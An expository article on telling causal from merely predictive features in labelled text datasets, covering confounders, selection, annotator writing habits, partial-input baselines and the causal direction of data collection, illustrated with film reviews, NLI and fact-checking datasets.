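# Causal and merely predictive features in labelled text datasets

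## Labelled text, prediction and causation

A labelled text dataset is a collection of texts, each labelled with a category, such as spam or legitimate, toxic or harmless, favourable or unfavourable. Researchers use these datasets to train classifiers, which are programs that assign categories to texts, and to measure how often the programs are right. A classifier can use any feature of a text that tends to occur with the category. Some of these features help determine the category, as the word "wonderful" helps make a film review favourable. Others only correlate with it. *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification* (Wang and Culotta, 2020) gives the example of "Spielberg", which contains no praise but correlates with favourable reviews because many of the director Steven Spielberg's films received them.

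A label is the category attached to a text. A feature is any checkable property of a text, such as its length, whether it contains a given word, or how many words it shares with another text. A feature is predictive if its presence changes the probability of a label in the dataset, for whatever reason. It is causal if changing it while the rest of the text stays the same would change the label in at least some texts. In a dataset of film reviews labelled positive or negative, for example, the word "wonderful" might be both predictive and causal, and "Spielberg" only predictive.

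### Film reviews and sentence pairs

Most of the examples in this field come from two tasks. One is deciding whether a film review is positive or negative. Data for this task are easy to collect because reviewers attach star ratings to their own texts. A widely used dataset contains 50,000 reviews from the film site IMDb, labelled positive if the rating is 7 or more out of 10 and negative if it is 4 or less. It excludes reviews with ratings in between. The task involves more than counting positive and negative words. Pang and Lee (2002), in *Thumbs up?*, pointed to the sentence "How could anyone sit through this movie?", in which no single word is obviously negative.

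The other task is natural language inference (NLI), in which a classifier receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or is neutral towards it. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, built the first large NLI dataset, the Stanford corpus known as SNLI. They showed crowdworkers the caption of a photo, without the photo, and asked them to write one caption that was definitely true, one that might be true, and one that was definitely false. For "Two dogs are running through a field", the instructions gave the examples "There are animals outdoors", "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" and "The pets are sitting on a couch". About 2,500 workers contributed to the 570,152 pairs. For roughly a tenth of the pairs, four more workers each chose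 a label, and any label picked by at least three of the five people became the "gold" label. About 98% of those pairs received a gold label, and 58% were unanimous.

SNLI's captions are short descriptions of visible scenes. Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017) therefore repeated the exercise in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, creating MultiNLI (MNLI), a corpus of 433,000 pairs whose premises come from ten genres, including telephone conversations, government documents, travel guides and fiction.

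The labels in the two tasks arise differently. A reviewer forms an opinion of a film and expresses it in both the text and the star rating. An SNLI or MNLI worker starts with a label and has to invent a sentence that fits it. Workers who must write many false sentences may fall back on a shortcut, such as negating the premise, and such shortcuts leave wording in the data that predicts the label.

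### Training a classifier and testing it

The simplest classifier that Wang and Culotta discuss reduces a text to a list *x* of word counts and computes

f(x; θ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−⟨x, θ⟩))

where θ holds one weight for each word in the vocabulary, and ⟨x, θ⟩ is the sum of every count multiplied by its weight. The result lies between 0 and 1 and serves as the probability of a positive label. Training means choosing the weights that give the smallest error on the labelled examples. Wang and Culotta fitted this model to sentences from film reviews and looked at words with large weights. On the positive side they found "enjoyable" and "masterpiece", but also "animated" and "spielberg". On the negative side were "boring" and "failure", along with "heavy" and "seagal", the surname of an actor known mostly for martial-arts films. "Seagal" had a larger weight than "failure". Classifiers built on neural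 language models replace the word counts with representations that register word order and context, but the usual training still rewards whatever lowers the error.

Researchers test a classifier on examples they kept out of training. SNLI reserves 10,000 pairs for development and 10,000 for the final test, and no caption occurs in more than one part. Holding out examples guards against memorising but not against the "Spielberg" problem, because the test reviews come from the same pool as the training reviews, and the name goes with praise in both.

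The assumption here is called i.i.d., "independent and identically distributed", which means that each example is a separate draw from one unchanging source. Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021) note in *Towards Causal Representation Learning* that the way a benchmark's training and test sets are constructed can guarantee that this assumption holds. There is no such guarantee for data outside the benchmark.

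Choosing a training method by its score on the ordinary test can mean picking the one that does worse when a shortcut changes. In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) planted artificial shortcuts in book reviews, news articles and film plot descriptions. In one version, an inserted token agreed with the label 70% of the time in one half of the training data and 90% in the other. They compared standard training with a method that penalises reliance on associations whose strength varies between the two halves. On the ordinary test, which uses fresh data resembling the training data, standard training scored higher in all nine set-ups, by 2.2 to 11.7 percentage points. When they reversed the shortcut, it scored lower in all nine, by 6.9 to 58.1 points. A complete reversal is an extreme case, and the classifiers were single linear layers on top of a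 frozen language model, so the gaps may not be the same size in other systems.

### Seeing, changing and imagining

"Goes with" and "determines" need separate notation. Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, sorts questions into three levels. A question at the lowest level, association, is how probable a positive label is given that a review contains "Spielberg". This probability is written P(Y | X) and can be found by counting. A question at the next level, intervention, is how probable a positive label would be if somebody put the name into reviews regardless of what the reviewers had written. This is written P(Y | do(X = x)), where "do" marks a value set from outside. The two probabilities can differ completely. Schölkopf and colleagues give the example that seeing open umbrellas suggests that it is raining, but closing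 them does not stop the rain.

The highest level is the counterfactual, a question about a particular case given what actually happened. For example, would this positive review, which contains the name, have been positive without it? Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, repeat an illustration of how this differs from an intervention. Someone offers you $10,000 for correctly predicting a coin flip, and you guess heads and lose. Guessing tails would have won you $10,000 on this flip, even though the choice between heads and tails makes no difference to average winnings. An average effect of zero can therefore hide large effects in individual cases, which is why the definition of a causal feature above refers to "at least some texts".

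A causal graph shows assumptions about which variables influence which. Each variable is a point, and an arrow from one to another means that the first may directly affect the second. Leaving out an arrow is a stronger assumption than drawing one, because it rules out a direct effect. The most important graph here has one variable with arrows to two others, and this common cause is called a confounder. In an example from Wang and colleagues, motivated people are more likely to enrol in a job-training programme and more likely to find work anyway, so graduates would do better than other people even if the training were useless.

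### "Spielberg" in a thousand reviews

Film quality can have the same role as motivation. In an invented set of 1,000 reviews, 500 are of good films and 500 are of poor ones. 80% of the good-film reviews are positive, compared with 20% of the poor-film reviews. The word "Spielberg" appears in 40% of the good-film reviews and 10% of the poor-film reviews, and within each group it appears at the same rate in positive and negative reviews.

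| Reviews | Positive | Negative | Share positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good film, "Spielberg" | 160 | 40 | 0.80 |
| Good film, no "Spielberg" | 240 | 60 | 0.80 |
| Poor film, "Spielberg" | 10 | 40 | 0.20 |
| Poor film, no "Spielberg" | 90 | 360 | 0.20 |
| All with "Spielberg" | 170 | 80 | 0.68 |
| All without "Spielberg" | 330 | 420 | 0.44 |

Over the whole dataset, P(positive | Spielberg) = 170/250 = 0.68 and P(positive | no Spielberg) = 330/750 = 0.44, a gap of 24 percentage points. A classifier that minimises its error will use the name if it has no better feature. The gap is zero when reviews of good films and reviews of other films are considered separately. It appears in the whole dataset because four in five reviews that mention Spielberg are of good films, compared with two in five of those that don't.

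Pearl gives a formula for graphs of this shape that uses observational data to calculate the probability of an outcome under an intervention. The formula takes the observed probability for each value of the confounder and averages them, weighting each by that value's share of the whole dataset.

P(positive | do(Spielberg)) = 0.80 × 0.5 + 0.20 × 0.5 = 0.50

The calculation for do(no Spielberg) uses the same numbers and also gives 0.50. Inserting or deleting the name would change nothing.

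This result is about Spielberg's name in a review. Hiring Spielberg may well make a film better, and better films get better reviews, so he can cause praise even though his name in the text does not. The result also assumes that film quality is the only thing connecting the name with the verdict, and it requires a column recording quality, which real review datasets do not have. Experimenters can avoid the problem of the missing column by creating the correlation themselves. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025) does this in its ActorCorr dataset by turning IMDb reviews that mention actors into templates and inserting chosen names.

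### "Wonderful" and "not"

The table would look different for "wonderful". It too is more common in reviews of good films, so some of its association with praise would come from film quality. But a gap would remain within each group, and changing "a wonderful film" to "a dreadful film" would usually reverse the verdict. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, makes the same contrast with the sentence "the pizza was amazing", supposing that both "pizza" and "amazing" correlate with positive reviews. Reviewers who dislike pizza are much easier to imagine than reviewers who use "amazing" as a complaint. Changing the subject to "the movie" preserves the sentiment, but changing the adjective to "greasy" alters it. Eisenstein writes that the sentiment of a film review should be invariant to the identities of the actors, "though not independent of" them.

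The word "not" is the hard case because it is plainly causal but has no fixed direction. It turns "good" into a negative verdict and "bad" into a positive one. If a dataset had equal numbers of each, inserting "not" everywhere could reverse every review without changing the share that are positive, much as in the coin flip. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) gives an NLI example in which the premise describes a differential that compounds to a hefty sum over time, and the hypothesis is "The differential will not grow". The correct label is contradiction, but nobody could tell what the label should be if the "not" were blanked out.

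Joshi and colleagues point out that negation is associated with contradiction in NLI datasets partly because crowdworkers tended to negate the premise. A classifier that answers "contradiction" whenever "not" appears has picked up this habit, but one that ignores "not" will misread sentences. So although ignoring "Spielberg" is reasonable, a classifier should neither ignore "not" nor rely on its correlation with the label in the data.

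### Why the distinction matters

The most practical reason to distinguish causal from merely predictive features is that data change. Suppose Spielberg's films get worse over a decade, so that his name now appears in 10% of reviews of good films and 40% of reviews of poor ones, with everything else as before. The share of positive reviews among those with the name falls from 0.68 to 0.32. A crude classifier that labels a review positive if it contains the name and negative otherwise would drop from 59% accuracy to 41%, even though reviewers' standards and the meanings of words have stayed the same. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (Feder, Keith and colleagues, 2022) describes a more serious example, in which a medical centre trains a classifier to detect diagnoses from patient records. Hospitals differ both in how often they see the condition and in how their staff write,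 so formatting markers come to predict the diagnosis. The markers no longer help at hospitals outside the training data, and accuracy falls.

Some non-causal correlations do not break down like this. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, give the example of the tides and the brightness of the night sky. The moon drives both and neither affects the other, but the correlation is stable and could be used for prediction. Knowing that a correlation is non-causal gives a reason to expect it to weaken when circumstances change, but how much it weakens depends on whether the common cause keeps working as before.

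Fairness is a separate concern, because a correlation can be stable and still do harm. Wang and Culotta give the example of toxic comment classifiers. Words for certain ethnic groups may correlate with the "toxic" label because those groups are often harassed. A classifier that relies on these words will flag harmless comments that discuss the groups, and will keep doing so as long as the harassment lasts. This is one reason "spurious correlation" has no settled meaning. In statistics, it means a correlation that is not causal. Bell and Wang surveyed the machine-learning literature and found very few papers that used a formal causal definition. Researchers objected to correlations on four other grounds: that they were irrelevant to the task, that they failed to generalise, that a human would not use them, or that they were harmful. One of these objections may apply to a correlation when the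 others do not.

The distinction also affects what a benchmark score means. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) reports that a small neural model, ELECTRA-Small, reached 89.4% on SNLI. The task is to label the relation between two sentences, and guessing scores about 33%, but the same architecture reached 61.6% when given only the hypothesis. The paper proposes 61.6% as the proper baseline. That seems sensible, though the figure measures how well the hypotheses alone predict the labels, and doesn't show how much a model that is also given the premise relies on the same cues. Tests on trained models address this more directly. In *UNMASK* (2026), removing word overlap between premise and hypothesis lowered the probability that MNLI classifiers gave to entailment by 15 points on average. Some of that drop may be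 legitimate, since replacing a shared word can also change the right answer.

Using a new test set is a partial remedy, and how much it helps depends on how the new set differs from the old one. Williams and colleagues put only five of MNLI's ten genres in the training set so that they could test on familiar and unfamiliar genres separately. ESIM, a neural network close to the best at the time, scored 72.3% on the familiar genres and 72.1% on the unfamiliar ones. The same MNLI-trained network scored 60.7% on SNLI, compared with 86.7% for a version trained on SNLI. SNLI is based on image captions, an unusual kind of text, which probably explains part of that difference. But MNLI's unfamiliar genres came from the same collection effort as the familiar ones, under much the same instructions, so testing on them can change the subject matter while keeping the writers' habits.

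## How a feature can predict a label without determining it

The word "Spielberg" predicts praise because a film's quality makes both the name and the praise more likely to appear. A shared cause is one of four ways a feature can come to predict a label it does not determine. The other three are the selection of texts for the dataset, the writing habits of annotators, and the rules researchers follow when they build the dataset. Each leaves a different trace in the data, and some traces are visible only to someone who knows how the data came about.

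### A common cause

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, describe a classifier that reads product reviews and predicts how many "helpful" votes each will receive. Suppose that books get more positive reviews than other products, and that people who buy books are also more likely to click "helpful". Positive wording will then predict votes across the site, even if no reader finds a positive review more useful than a negative one.

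An association produced by a common cause shrinks or disappears when an analyst splits the data by that cause, as the "Spielberg" gap did within good films and within poor ones. Here the analyst would split the data by type of product. Some association may remain for a legitimate reason. Veitch and colleagues suggest that an enthusiastic reviewer may write a longer, more detailed and therefore more helpful review. The method also requires somebody to have thought of the common cause and recorded it. The strength of the association depends on the mix of products, so it can change if books are rare in the training data and common where the classifier is used.

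### Selection

Veitch and colleagues illustrate selection with a dataset that includes only films with at least 100 reviews. Most romantic comedies might reach that number, but only excellent horror films would. An invented set of 400 films shows the effect of a filter that lets in every romantic comedy but only the good horror films.

| | All films | Films in the dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Good horror | 100 | 100 |
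| Poor horror | 100 | 0 |
| Good romantic comedy | 100 | 100 |
| Poor romantic comedy | 100 | 100 |
| Share of horror that is good | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Share of romantic comedy that is good | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Genre carries no information about quality across all 400 films, but every horror film among the 300 in the dataset is good. A classifier trained on the dataset to predict quality from plot summaries would therefore learn to treat "haunted" as strong evidence that a film is good. The rule "horror films are good" holds for every horror film in the dataset but for only half of all 200 horror films. If the filter had also let in 20 of the poor horror films, the link would be weaker, because only 100 of the dataset's 120 horror films (83%) would be good.

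In this example, genre and quality both affect whether a film enters the dataset, and nothing causes both of them. The filter makes a combination of feature and label rarer in the dataset than in the world. Splitting the dataset by a third variable will not generally remove the association, because every film in it has already passed the filter. An analyst with only the dataset can see that it contains no poor horror films, but would need information about the films that were left out to tell whether the filter removed them or nobody ever made any.

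Researchers can also introduce selection while trying to clean a dataset. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) considered deleting the examples in which a simple cue reveals the label. They point out that removing every contradiction that contains "no" would leave the word mostly in neutral and entailed examples. "No" would then still predict the label, but as evidence against contradiction.

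### Annotators' writing habits

SNLI and MNLI workers wrote each hypothesis to fit a label, so the label influences the wording. The wording alone does not determine the label, since a sentence such as "A boy is asleep" follows from some premises and contradicts others. Researchers usually check for the label's influence with a hypothesis-only test, in which they train and test a classifier on the hypotheses and their labels without the premises. If the wording did not help predict the label, the classifier could do no better than the majority baseline, which is the score from always choosing the most common label.

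Gururangan and colleagues ran the test with fastText, a simple classifier that uses words and pairs of adjacent words. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues ran it at about the same time with a neural network that processes the whole sentence (*Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, 2018). The table gives accuracy in per cent; the MNLI figures from Poliak and colleagues are for the MNLI development data.

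| Dataset | Majority baseline | Gururangan and colleagues | Poliak and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 34 | 67.0 | 69.0 |
| MNLI, familiar genres | 35 | 53.9 | 55.5 |
| MNLI, unfamiliar genres | 35 | 52.3 | 55.2 |

To find the words responsible, Poliak and colleagues computed how often each label accompanies a word:

p(label | word) = count(word, label) / count(word)

In one study's SNLI sample, all 52 hypotheses containing "Nobody" were contradictions, as were 88% of the 108 containing "sleeping". Gururangan and colleagues used a related measure and found similar words. The two studies suggest that the crowd workers who wrote the hypotheses relied on a handful of strategies.

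| Label | Words tied to it | Likely writing strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | "animal", "instrument", "outdoors", "least" | Replace a specific word with a general one, or an exact number with "at least" |
| Neutral | "tall", "sad", "first", "because" | Add a plausible detail or motive that the caption does not settle |
| Contradiction | "nobody", "no", "sleeping", "cat" | Deny that anyone is there, send people to sleep, or turn a dog into a cat |

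Sleep is a convenient choice because it contradicts almost any activity. "Cat" is probably in the table because many of the photos behind SNLI's captions show dogs. The instructions may also have influenced the workers' choice of words. Their sample entailment, "There are animals outdoors", contains two of the words in the table, and their sample neutral sentence ends with a purpose ("to catch a stick"). Gururangan and colleagues found that this pattern is typical of neutral hypotheses, and they think the example primed the workers.

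Hypothesis length also predicts the label. The median neutral hypothesis in SNLI has 9 tokens (words and punctuation marks), while 60% of entailed ones have 7 or fewer. Some workers seem to have written entailments by deleting words from the premise. Every word also occurs in the premise in 8.8% of entailed hypotheses, compared with 0.2% of the others.

Even the most predictive words appear in only a small share of hypotheses, so the 67% comes from many habits combined. Several of these words also help determine the label when read with the premise. "Sleeping", for example, contradicts a premise about someone running. The habits explain why the word predicts contradiction so well when the premise is hidden. Researchers have also modelled such habits as a form of selection, in which workers draft sentences and reject some of them depending on their words and labels.

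If the signal comes from people writing hypotheses to order, a hypothesis-only classifier should beat the majority baseline by less on datasets where people only judged sentence pairs that a program had put together. Poliak and colleagues found roughly this in five such datasets. The classifier did no better than the baseline on three of them, and beat it by 5 to 7 points on the test data of the other two, compared with 35 points on SNLI. But the majority baselines were higher in these datasets, and some of the datasets were small, so the comparison with SNLI is imperfect.

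Besides the habits above, which many workers share, workers have habits of their own, and these matter more when a few people write most of a dataset. Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, studied these individual habits in MNLI and two multiple-choice question datasets, OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA. They first added the identity of each example's writer to the input of a BERT classifier, which raised accuracy from 52.2% to 56.4% on OpenBookQA and from 82.9% to 84.5% on MNLI. The rise on CommonsenseQA, from 53.6% to 55.3%, was not statistically significant.

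They then trained BERT to identify the writer from the text alone. It recognised the five most productive CommonsenseQA writers with F1 scores between 0.76 and 0.91. (F1 combines false alarms and missed cases into one number, and 1 is perfect.) The scores for MNLI's writers were below 0.5.

Finally, Geva and colleagues tested models on examples from writers absent from the training data. On OpenBookQA, accuracy for five groups of less productive writers was 12 to 23 points lower than on random splits of the same size. Results on CommonsenseQA and MNLI were mixed. A drop might only mean that the new writers' questions were harder, so they also moved 10% to 30% of individual productive writers' examples into the training set. Accuracy on each writer's remaining examples rose by 10 to 20 points for OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, which suggests that personal style played a role. Accuracy hardly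 changed for MNLI, which has about 400,000 examples from 380 people.

Annotators' personal habits therefore create a link between feature and label that weakens when the annotators change. Geva and colleagues recommend using different annotators for training and test data. This is good advice, but it would not catch habits that all the annotators picked up from the same instructions.

### Rules for building the dataset

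Sometimes the way a dataset is built makes examples with one label look different. FN+, one of the ten datasets that Poliak and colleagues studied, contains hypotheses made by replacing a word in the premise. For many of the non-entailed examples, its builders used a replacement that people had rejected as a paraphrase, which produced sentences like "That is the way the system creations". In samples of 50 hypotheses that Poliak and colleagues' classifier had labelled correctly, 88% of the entailed ones were grammatical, compared with 20% of the non-entailed ones. Bad grammar therefore predicts "not entailed", although the label is supposed to depend on meaning.

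Fact-checking data have a similar problem. FEVER is a dataset of claims paired with evidence from Wikipedia, and the label records whether the evidence supports the claim, refutes it, or is not enough to decide. Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, trained BERT on the claims alone. It reached 61.7%, against a majority baseline of 33.3%, and was only 8% behind a leading system that also read the evidence. To find the phrases responsible they used a score called local mutual information:

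LMI(phrase, label) = p(phrase, label) × log( p(label | phrase) / p(label) )

The first factor keeps very rare phrases from dominating the ranking, as they would if the score used p(label | phrase) alone. The top phrase for refuted claims was "did not", followed closely by "yet to", "refused to" and "failed to". In the training data, 83% of occurrences of "did not" were in refuted claims. Schuster and colleagues attribute this to annotators producing false claims by altering true ones.

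A claim-only classifier might instead be using knowledge of the world, since some claims are obviously false. To test this, Schuster and colleagues trained another classifier, which scored 57.3% with word representations learned from a large body of text and 54.1% with random ones. Knowledge in the word representations therefore adds only about 3 points, and most of the signal comes from the FEVER claims themselves.

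A classifier can also predict the labels of naturally occurring claims from the claims alone. *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (2020) compared FEVER with two datasets of such claims, MultiFC and LIAR-PLUS. On FEVER, a RoBERTa classifier scored 61.5% with the claim alone and 88.9% with the evidence added. On the other two datasets, it did better with the claim alone. The sentence paired with each claim in those datasets isn't really evidence, which would explain why adding it didn't help. The paper describes FEVER's bias as more serious because it comes from writing claims artificially.

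Evidence can also have features that predict a label without determining it. Dataset builders can create "not enough information" examples by inserting a fixed marker meaning "no evidence", attaching an unrelated passage, or finding a passage on the right subject that neither supports nor refutes the claim. Qiu, Han and Huang (2026) compared these methods in *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency* using SciFact, a dataset of scientific claims. They kept the claims comparable and changed only the evidence in the "not enough information" examples.

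Classifiers trained with the fixed marker had an F1 score of 1.000 on that label when the test examples also contained the marker, and 0.000 when the test evidence was related but inconclusive. This happened with three models, each trained five times. Qiu and colleagues also had 54 test examples that human reviewers confirmed to be related but inconclusive. The DeBERTa classifier labelled none of these correctly after training with the marker, 22% after training with unrelated passages, and 69% after training with passages that resembled the claim but did not settle it.

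The marker is an extreme case, chosen because it is easy to exploit. The 54 examples are too few for fine comparisons, but the gap between 0% and 69% is too large for that to matter much. Training with the marker had the same effect on Qwen2.5-7B, a language model that started out better at the task. It recognised 96% of the 54 examples before any further training, partly because it overused the label, and 1% afterwards.

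A rule used to build a dataset can create an almost perfect link between a feature and a label that has little to do with the text's meaning. That link can disappear as soon as the builders change the rule.

### Datasets written by language models

Language models now write many datasets that crowdworkers would once have written, and they can reproduce the crowdworkers' habits more strongly. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, Proebsting and Poliak (2025) had GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral follow SNLI's instructions to write hypotheses for a third of its training premises. A BERT classifier that saw only the hypotheses scored between 86% and 96% on these datasets, and 72% on the human-written SNLI. Incorrect labels can't explain the difference, because in a manual check Proebsting and Poliak agreed with 94.3% of GPT-4's labels and 92.7% of SNLI's.

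The models repeated themselves far more than people did. GPT-4 used "swimming in a pool" more than 10,000 times in the training data it generated, and 92% of its hypotheses containing "swimming" were contradictions. A classifier given only the ten most informative words exceeded 60% accuracy on each model's data but barely beat the majority baseline on SNLI. Some of the words came from the instructions, such as "there", which opens the example entailment. Of the Mistral hypotheses that contained it, 99% were entailments. "Someone" and "catch", from the example of a neutral sentence, predicted a neutral label in Llama's data. This gives some support to the idea that the same example primed SNLI's workers.

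These models were from 2023, and Proebsting and Poliak deliberately left their output unfiltered. Chomphooyod, Ngui and colleagues (2026), in *SEA-NLI*, used GPT-5.2 to write 2,160 sentence pairs about the cultures of eight Southeast Asian countries, and tried to prevent the problem. They told the model not to write contradictions by simple negation or use words such as "might" in neutral sentences. Hypotheses for the same premise could differ in length by at most four words. They then kept only pairs that both a word-count classifier and an existing NLI model got wrong, and had GPT-5.2 rewrite the rest. Only 2% of 23,712 candidates passed in the first round. Native speakers checked the final pairs.

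Two versions of Google's Gemma 3 then answered without seeing the premises. They had F1 scores between 21 and 29 out of 100, below the 33.3 expected from random guessing. With the premises, they scored between 76 and 88. Chomphooyod and colleagues conclude that the dataset is robust against simple annotation artifacts.

The result is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence of clean data than it looks. Unlike fastText, which was trained on SNLI's hypotheses, the models seem to have answered from a prompt without first training on SEA-NLI's, so they would have had no chance to learn patterns peculiar to this dataset. They may also have defaulted to "neutral", which is a sensible answer when the premise is missing. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) notes that prompted language models often favour particular labels whatever the input. With three equally common labels, a model that always answered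 "neutral" would get an average F1 of 16.7, so a score in the twenties does not require unusually clean data. The filter may also have lowered the scores, because removing everything a classifier gets right tends to leave examples in which familiar cues point to the wrong label.

Chomphooyod and colleagues found a remaining pattern in hypothesis length. Labelling the longest hypotheses entailed, the middle ones contradictory and the shortest neutral scored 39 on the normal part of the dataset and 54 on the hard part. They attribute the 54 to an excess of entailed examples in the hard part. This rule also requires comparing hypotheses with one another, which a model cannot do if it reads them one at a time. Length still carries some information about the label, and the pattern is the reverse of the one in SNLI, where neutral hypotheses are the long ones.

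### What a partial-input test can show

Hypothesis-only and claim-only tests are partial-input tests, which train and test a classifier on one part of each example. A high score shows that this part carries information about the label. The score indicates only the minimum amount of information, because a better classifier might find more. On SNLI, for example, fastText scored 67%, while Proebsting and Poliak's BERT classifier scored 72%.

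The score does not show where the information came from. Poliak and colleagues' hypothesis-only classifier reached 86.6% on the SPR dataset, where the majority baseline was 65.4% and the best published system had scored 80.6%. SPR includes hypotheses such as "Experts were sentient" and "The campaign was sentient". Guessing that the first is true and the second false takes knowledge of experts and campaigns that also holds outside the dataset. Researchers should therefore examine the words and how the dataset was constructed before calling the cause of such a score an artifact. The score also does not show that a classifier given the whole input ignores the premise, a point argued in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (Srikanth and Rudinger, 2022).

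A low score is even less conclusive. In *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) built a version of SNLI to show why. They added one code word to each premise (A, C or E) and one to each hypothesis (B, D or F), and the pair of code words determined the label.

| | B in hypothesis | D in hypothesis | F in hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A in premise | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
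| C in premise | Contradiction | Entailment | Neutral |
| E in premise | Neutral | Contradiction | Entailment |

Every row and every column contains each label once. If the nine pairs are equally common, a single code word gives no information about the label, and neither a premise-only nor a hypothesis-only test can detect the scheme. A classifier given both sentences can get every answer right by memorising the nine pairs.

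Feng and colleagues also looked for such combinations in the real SNLI. They gave a hypothesis-only BERT classifier one extra word, the last noun of the premise. Accuracy rose from 70.1% to 74.6%, so the classifier solved 15% of the examples it could not solve from the hypothesis alone. In one of these, the hypothesis was "The young boy is crying" and the extra word was "camera". The classifier switched from entailment to contradiction, which was correct because the boy in the premise was smiling at the camera. Feng and colleagues call this an artifact because the noun looks useless to a human reader. That is debatable here, since people who face a camera usually smile, in SNLI's photos and elsewhere.

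## What it means for a feature of a text to cause its label

Under the definition given at the start, a feature is causal if changing it would change the label in at least some texts. But a text can have three labels. The intended label is the one the task's definition calls for, the recorded label is the one in the dataset, and the predicted label is the one a trained classifier gives. "Causal feature" can mean a feature that affects any one of these labels, and a feature may affect one without affecting another.

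The word "not" can affect the correct label without affecting the recorded one. Suppose an SNLI worker sees the caption "Two dogs are running through a field" and writes "The dogs are not running" as the contradiction. Deleting "not" would turn the contradiction into an entailment, so the word helps determine the correct label. But the recorded label was set before the worker chose any words, because the task was to write a contradiction. If somebody deleted "not" afterwards, the recorded label would still be "contradiction". About a tenth of SNLI's pairs are an exception, because four more workers read and labelled them. In those pairs, "not" could affect the workers' votes and so the gold label.

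Dialect can affect the recorded label without affecting the intended one. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, compare "I saw him yesterday" with "I saw his ass yesterday". The second is in African American English, a dialect common among Black Americans but not limited to them, and speakers of the dialect don't consider the sentence toxic. An annotator who doesn't know the dialect may still label it offensive.

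Replacing the name "Seagal" with another actor's name could change the prediction of Wang and Culotta's film-review classifier, but it would not change the reviewer's opinion or star rating. Classifiers can also ignore features that affect the correct label. A hypothesis-only classifier predicts the same label for a given hypothesis whatever the premise is, even though a different premise often calls for a different label. Finding out which features a trained model relies on therefore requires different tests from finding out which features cause the label.

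### Which came first, the text or the label

Whether a feature could have affected the recorded label depends on how people collected the data. An annotator who reads a comment and marks it as toxic produces text-to-label data, in which any word in the comment might have influenced the decision. An SNLI worker who writes a sentence to fit a label produces label-to-text data, in which the label influenced the words.

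In *Causal Direction of Data Collection Matters*, Jin, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021) classify language tasks by whether the input or the output came first. Whichever one people produced in response to the other is the effect. They call predicting an effect from its cause "causal learning" and predicting a cause from its effect "anticausal learning".

| Direction | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Input causes output (causal learning) | Summarisation, parsing, tagging, information extraction, describing data in words |
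| Output causes input (anticausal learning) | Identifying attributes of an author, classifying the sentiment of reviews |
| Depends on the dataset | Translation, question answering, question generation, changing a text's style, identifying a writer's intent |

Some tasks, such as question answering, have no fixed causal direction. For the SQuAD dataset, annotators started with a passage and wrote questions about it, so the answers came first. Natural Questions started with search queries, and annotators supplied the answers.

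The classification does not include NLI, and SNLI does not fit neatly into it. In SNLI, the caption came first, then the label, then the hypothesis. For each caption, workers wrote one hypothesis for each label, so the caption did not influence which labels they used. The caption and the label together produced the hypothesis.

### Independent mechanisms

Jin and colleagues expect causal direction to matter because of the principle of independent causal mechanisms, under which the process that generates a cause and the process that turns it into an effect contain no information about each other, and either can change while the other stays the same. For example, a person who asks a question may know nothing about the person who will answer it. The principle holds only approximately, since a teacher, for example, may adapt questions to the pupils.

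In symbols, P(cause) and P(effect | cause) are independent in this sense, but P(effect) and P(cause | effect) generally are not. An invented example shows the difference. Suppose people who like a film use "wonderful" in 30% of their reviews, and people who dislike it use the word in 5%. If half of all reviewers like the film,

P(wonderful) = 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.175

P(liked | wonderful) = 0.15 / 0.175 = 0.86

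If only a fifth of them like it,

P(wonderful) = 0.2 × 0.30 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.10

P(liked | wonderful) = 0.06 / 0.10 = 0.60

Reviewers' habits are the same in both cases, but the word has become rarer and is now weaker evidence of a favourable opinion. In text-to-label data, by contrast, annotators with fixed standards would give a text the same label no matter how common such texts became.

Jin and colleagues draw two predictions from this. The first is that semi-supervised learning, which adds unlabelled inputs to the labelled training examples, should help when the label caused the text but not when the text caused the label. When the label caused the text, the distribution of texts contains information about how texts relate to labels, whereas knowing which texts are common does not reveal how annotators judge them. The second is that domain adaptation, in which researchers use a few labelled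 examples to adjust a model trained on one source of data to another, should work better when the text caused the label. The rule that turns inputs into outputs is then more likely to be the same in both sources.

They tested the predictions by collecting published results, and both averages came out as expected.

| Technique | Average gain, causal learning | Average gain, anticausal learning | p-value |
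|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-supervised learning | 0.04 points (55 results) | 1.70 points (50 results) | 0.011 |
| Domain adaptation | 5.18 points (22 results) | 1.26 points (11 results) | 0.023 |

The evidence is suggestive, but the tasks differ in more than causal direction. Parsing and summarisation produce structures or whole texts, whereas sentiment classification chooses among a few labels, and this difference alone could affect how much unlabelled data help. The gains from semi-supervised learning on causal tasks had a standard deviation of 4.23 points, about a hundred times the average gain. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that selection bias and unequal research effort across tasks may have exaggerated the differences.

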